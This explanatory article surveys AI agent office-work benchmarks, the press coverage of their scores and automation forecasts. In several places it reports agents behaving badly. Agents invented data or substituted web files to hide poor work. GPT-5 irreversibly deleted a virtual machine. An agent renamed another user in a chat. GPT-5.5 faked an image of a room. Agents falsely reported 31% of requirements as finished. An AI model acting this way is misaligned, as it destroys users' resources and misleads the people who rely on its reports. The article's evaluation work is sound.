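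No current model could read the descriptions of so many tools at once, so the agent describes what it needs and a search program returns the tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning. The researchers compared this search method with the text-based browser and with an ideal case where they gave the agent a small set of suitable tools for each task. The table shows the full completion rates on the 175 adapted tasks.

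| Model | Browser | Tool search | Suitable tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1's 48.0% is the highest rate in any of these studies, but the short list of suitable tools it was given was also a hint about how to do the task. Tool search gives no such hint, yet it helped five of the six models. GPT-5 reached 42.3% with tool search, slightly above MUSE's record on the original tasks, without practising on any of them.

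Tool search also reduced the average cost of a task from $2.20 to $0.85 for GPT-5 and from $14.58 to $7.29 for Claude Opus 4.1, largely because a tool returns only the information requested, while a browser returns the whole page. GPT-5-mini was the only model whose completion rate did not improve. Its searches found only about a third of the tools it needed.

GPT-4.1 sometimes found the right tools but still failed to follow the instructions. For example, it deleted only some of the code repositories when the task was to delete all of them.

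The Azure tasks were harder. GPT-5 and both Claude models completed nine of the ten simple ones, such as deleting a particular resource. No model completed more than one of the seven complex ones, which included repairing a broken application. The agents tended to assume the most common cause of a fault without checking, and often did not test whether their repairs had worked. GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which cannot be undone.

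## What the scores have implied for automation forecasts, 2025 to December 2026

In the 2025 revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues reported that the best agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. They concluded that agents could do a good portion of the simpler tasks alone, but could not yet do the longer and harder ones. They warned against predictions about whole jobs, but suggested that the scores might indicate which tasks within a job AI could speed up or take over. They left further analysis to labor specialists.

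The warning matters more for high scores than for low ones. An agent that finished all 175 tasks might still fail at everything the benchmark didn't test, whereas failing at the routine part of a job is enough to show that an agent can't do the whole job. Xu and colleagues conclude from the low score that a big gap separated agents from most of the jobs people do, which was a fair inference, but only about the agents they tested.

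### How the press read the figures

Many news reports were less careful. In 2025, Futurism reassured readers that AI was not coming for their careers because it "literally can't". Tech.co's *A Fake Company Staffed Only With AI Agents Was a Total Disaster* presented the 24% completion rate as the best that a company run only by agents could achieve. Both outlets misdescribed the experiment, which did not measure whether agents could run a company. Each agent worked on one task at a time, and the language models that played its colleagues were part of the test environment.

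In June 2025, The Register published *AI agents get office tasks wrong around 70% of the time*. The arithmetic is correct, since Gemini 2.5 Pro fully completed 30.3% of tasks, but a task counts as failed whether the agent missed one point or never started. On an average task, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 48% of the available points.

News outlets also kept citing the figures after better agents had appeared. Around November 2025, Futurism cited the 70% failure rate as a recent finding, although the MUSE framework had reduced it to 59% in October. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI fails as autonomous employee in simulated company experiment* presented the experiment as evidence of what "current AI" could do, although one of the models it listed, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

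### From 175 tasks to an occupation

A completion rate counts every task equally, however much time people spend on that kind of work, so the mix of tasks affects the result. Software engineering, which agents were relatively good at, supplies 69 of the 175 tasks. If the six named departments counted equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would fall from 30.3% to 24.6%. Neither weighting matches a real company. To estimate how much of an accountant's job an agent could do, a researcher would need data on how accountants spend their time and far more finance tasks than the benchmark's 12.

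Agent benchmarks as a group also represent the labor market poorly. Wang and colleagues matched 43 of them to American occupations and estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. Law was 70% digital and accounted for 0.3% of the examples. The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely omitted dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. TheAgentCompany covers this better because many of its tasks require a conversation.

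Poor coverage doesn't prove that agents are bad at the missing work. Wang and colleagues point out that software can do tasks in many fields, so an agent that gets better at programming may get better at other work too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, provides some evidence for this. It found that agents wrote programs to solve nearly every task, even visual design tasks that people did by hand on the screen.

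### The missing human score

Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to measure how well professionals do the 175 tasks. The testers' success shows that the tasks can be done, but not how often an employee would pass every checkpoint on the first attempt. The headlines implicitly compared agents with a worker who never fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached half the human rate if real employees fully completed 60% of the tasks, and about a third if they completed 95%. Employees could also lose points because the evaluators are rigid, for example if they questioned colleagues in a group chat, as MUSE did.

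Wang, Shao and colleagues came closest to making the comparison. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands with GPT-4o, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. They took some tasks from TheAgentCompany and added others, mainly in writing and design.

The agents did worse work than people, and they sometimes hid this by inventing data. When an agent could not read a file the user had supplied, it might use a different file from the web instead. But the agents took at least 88.3% less time than the average person and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less.

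Whether an employer saves money then depends on how much checking the work needs. Suppose an agent costs 10% of what a person costs, someone checks everything it produces, and a person redoes every failed task from scratch. If p is the full completion rate and k is the cost of checking, as a share of the cost of doing the task by hand, then:

cost of delegating = 0.1 + k + (1 − p)

Delegating is cheaper than doing the work by hand only if this total is below 1, which means p must be greater than 0.1 + k. At a completion rate of 30.3%, checking must cost less than about a fifth as much as doing the task. At 80%, the limit rises to 70%. A chat message takes seconds to check, but checking a tax form properly may take almost as long as filling it in. The formula underestimates the benefit of delegating by ignoring the time that half-finished work can save, but overestimates it by assuming that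 the checker catches every mistake.

The freelancers' own use of AI fits this reasoning. They could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their activities involved AI. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that people worked 24.3% more efficiently when they used AI to help with their usual way of working, but were 17.7% slower when they used it to automate the work, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The freelancers chose how to use AI, so differences between people or tasks may explain part of the gap. More reliable agents could reverse the slowdown.

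An agent with a low completion rate can therefore still be useful, and a high rate does not imply that a job will disappear. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the second point in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* about three newer benchmarks whose tasks are also well defined. They expect AI that scores well on these benchmarks to change professions the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They argue that a benchmark would need more complete tasks, set in the messy context of real work, to show that AI could replace whole jobs.

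### Later tests, with more of the mess

Several research groups have since built similar tests. These tests use different tasks and rules for success, so their scores are not a continuation of the rise from 24% to 41% on TheAgentCompany.

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) examines what happens when the person who writes a task also selects its files. TheAgentCompany contains only the systems and data that its tasks need, whereas a real company has years of irrelevant documents. Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated records. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry then wrote eight tasks based on events in its history.

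Three agents attempted each task with everything an employee in the relevant job could see, and again with a small set of files that one of the experts had picked. The median set had nine files. In four of the tasks, the employee could see 775 files.

The agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the experts' files and 68.0% with all the employee's files. They scored lower with all the files because they found the evidence they needed less often. When they had read that evidence, they did about equally well in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all from one company, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 to almost 16 percentage points. Still, the result gives a reason to suspect that a tidy simulated company makes agents look more capable than they would be in a real one.

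*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether agents can get through a whole workday. In each of its 56 simulated companies, the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It must handle routine duties, respond to new events and advance a project, parts of which only its colleagues can do. The agent solves the day only if it meets every required responsibility and does nothing the rules prohibit.

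Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days (39 of 56) and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The best result is impressive under such a strict rule, but it is some way short of the reliability an employer would want from an unsupervised worker. If failures were random, the top model would solve all five days of a working week only 16% of the time.

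In ORGWorld, an agent that takes a prohibited action loses credit for the whole day. This rule corrects an omission in TheAgentCompany, whose scoring formula has no deduction for harm. The agent that renamed another user in TheAgentCompany's chat could miss points for its task, but it could not be penalized for the renaming.

Current agents did much worse on *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a software development test from November 2026. It gave them 101 programming assignments in an organization with 26 simulated colleagues. The agents started with a brief handoff note and had to gather the requirements from colleagues and company records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of the new code but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

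Communication explains only part of this. When Xuan gave two of the models all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not follow up when someone put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests, so an employer who trusted those reports would have discovered the faults later.

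Claude Fable 5.2's score of 69.6% and SWE-CoWork's figure of under 8% appeared less than three weeks apart, and both come from agents working among simulated colleagues. No single percentage describes how much office work AI can do, and even the gap between models' scores depends on the test. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the top six models each passed between 41% and 46% of 122 public professional tasks from 55 sub-industries.

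### Real projects and human judges

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, rather than simulated work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and the company Scale AI. It has 240 projects, which took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Most are visual, such as product animations and floor plans. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

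The score therefore depends partly on a human standard, which is demanding, since a second professional would probably lose some of these comparisons too.

The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, or about 38 projects instead of six. Some of the rise comes from giving agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham note that the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result. The original 2.5% probably understated what AI could do in 2025, much as TheAgentCompany's early scores did before MUSE and better tools raised them.

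Errors in grading can also push scores up. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake a picture of a room, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

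TheAgentCompany's language-model judge dates from 2024, so it may be less reliable when grading 2026 models. Most of its decisions are much simpler than assessing an animation, but newer agents may make mistakes that are harder for it to spot.

### Forecasts of automation

TheAgentCompany's own record is too short to support a forecast. A straight line from 24.0% in December 2024 to 41.1% in October 2025 rises by 1.7 percentage points a month and would reach 100% in about August 2028. But the 17-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the line could reach 100% at any time from the summer of 2027 to 2032. Faulty evaluators may also keep every agent below 100%.

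The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its forecasts from programming and AI research instead of office work. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of coding task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers.

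Time horizons would be an even less certain guide to office work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that agents on the Remote Labor Index did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer. This also casts some doubt on the idea that agents failed tasks in TheAgentCompany because the tasks were long. Xu and colleagues broke down their results by website and department, but not by how long each task takes a person.

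Forecast timelines became much shorter in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

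They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They reason that AI that speeds up AI research will soon produce better AI, which can then learn the rest of white-collar work. If so, an agent's trouble with spreadsheets in 2025 is weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2027.

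The argument depends heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Lifland and colleagues' methods give arrival dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they think it very unlikely that these would change the main conclusions.

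Even if forecasters correctly predicted what agents could do, they would still not know how quickly employers would use them. Employers would still have to give agents access to company systems, check the work and take responsibility for mistakes. According to The Register, the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls.

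People who run agents in real businesses can be more optimistic. Fortune (2026) interviewed Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, which put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office. He said that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better, and described agents that now hire staff and manage supply chains. Although Petersson has a stake in the technology and a vending machine is a small business, his examples involve real customers and employees, which no simulated company has.

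Computing and mathematics, the field in which agent benchmarks are concentrated, had 7.6% of American jobs in the 2024 data that Wang and colleagues used. If agents learned to do all of that work and nothing else, they would directly affect about one job in 13. The AI Futures Project's forecast also covers the rest of white-collar work. The 7.6% figure is from 2024, so it can't be used to tell whether AI has reduced the number of people working in the field since then.
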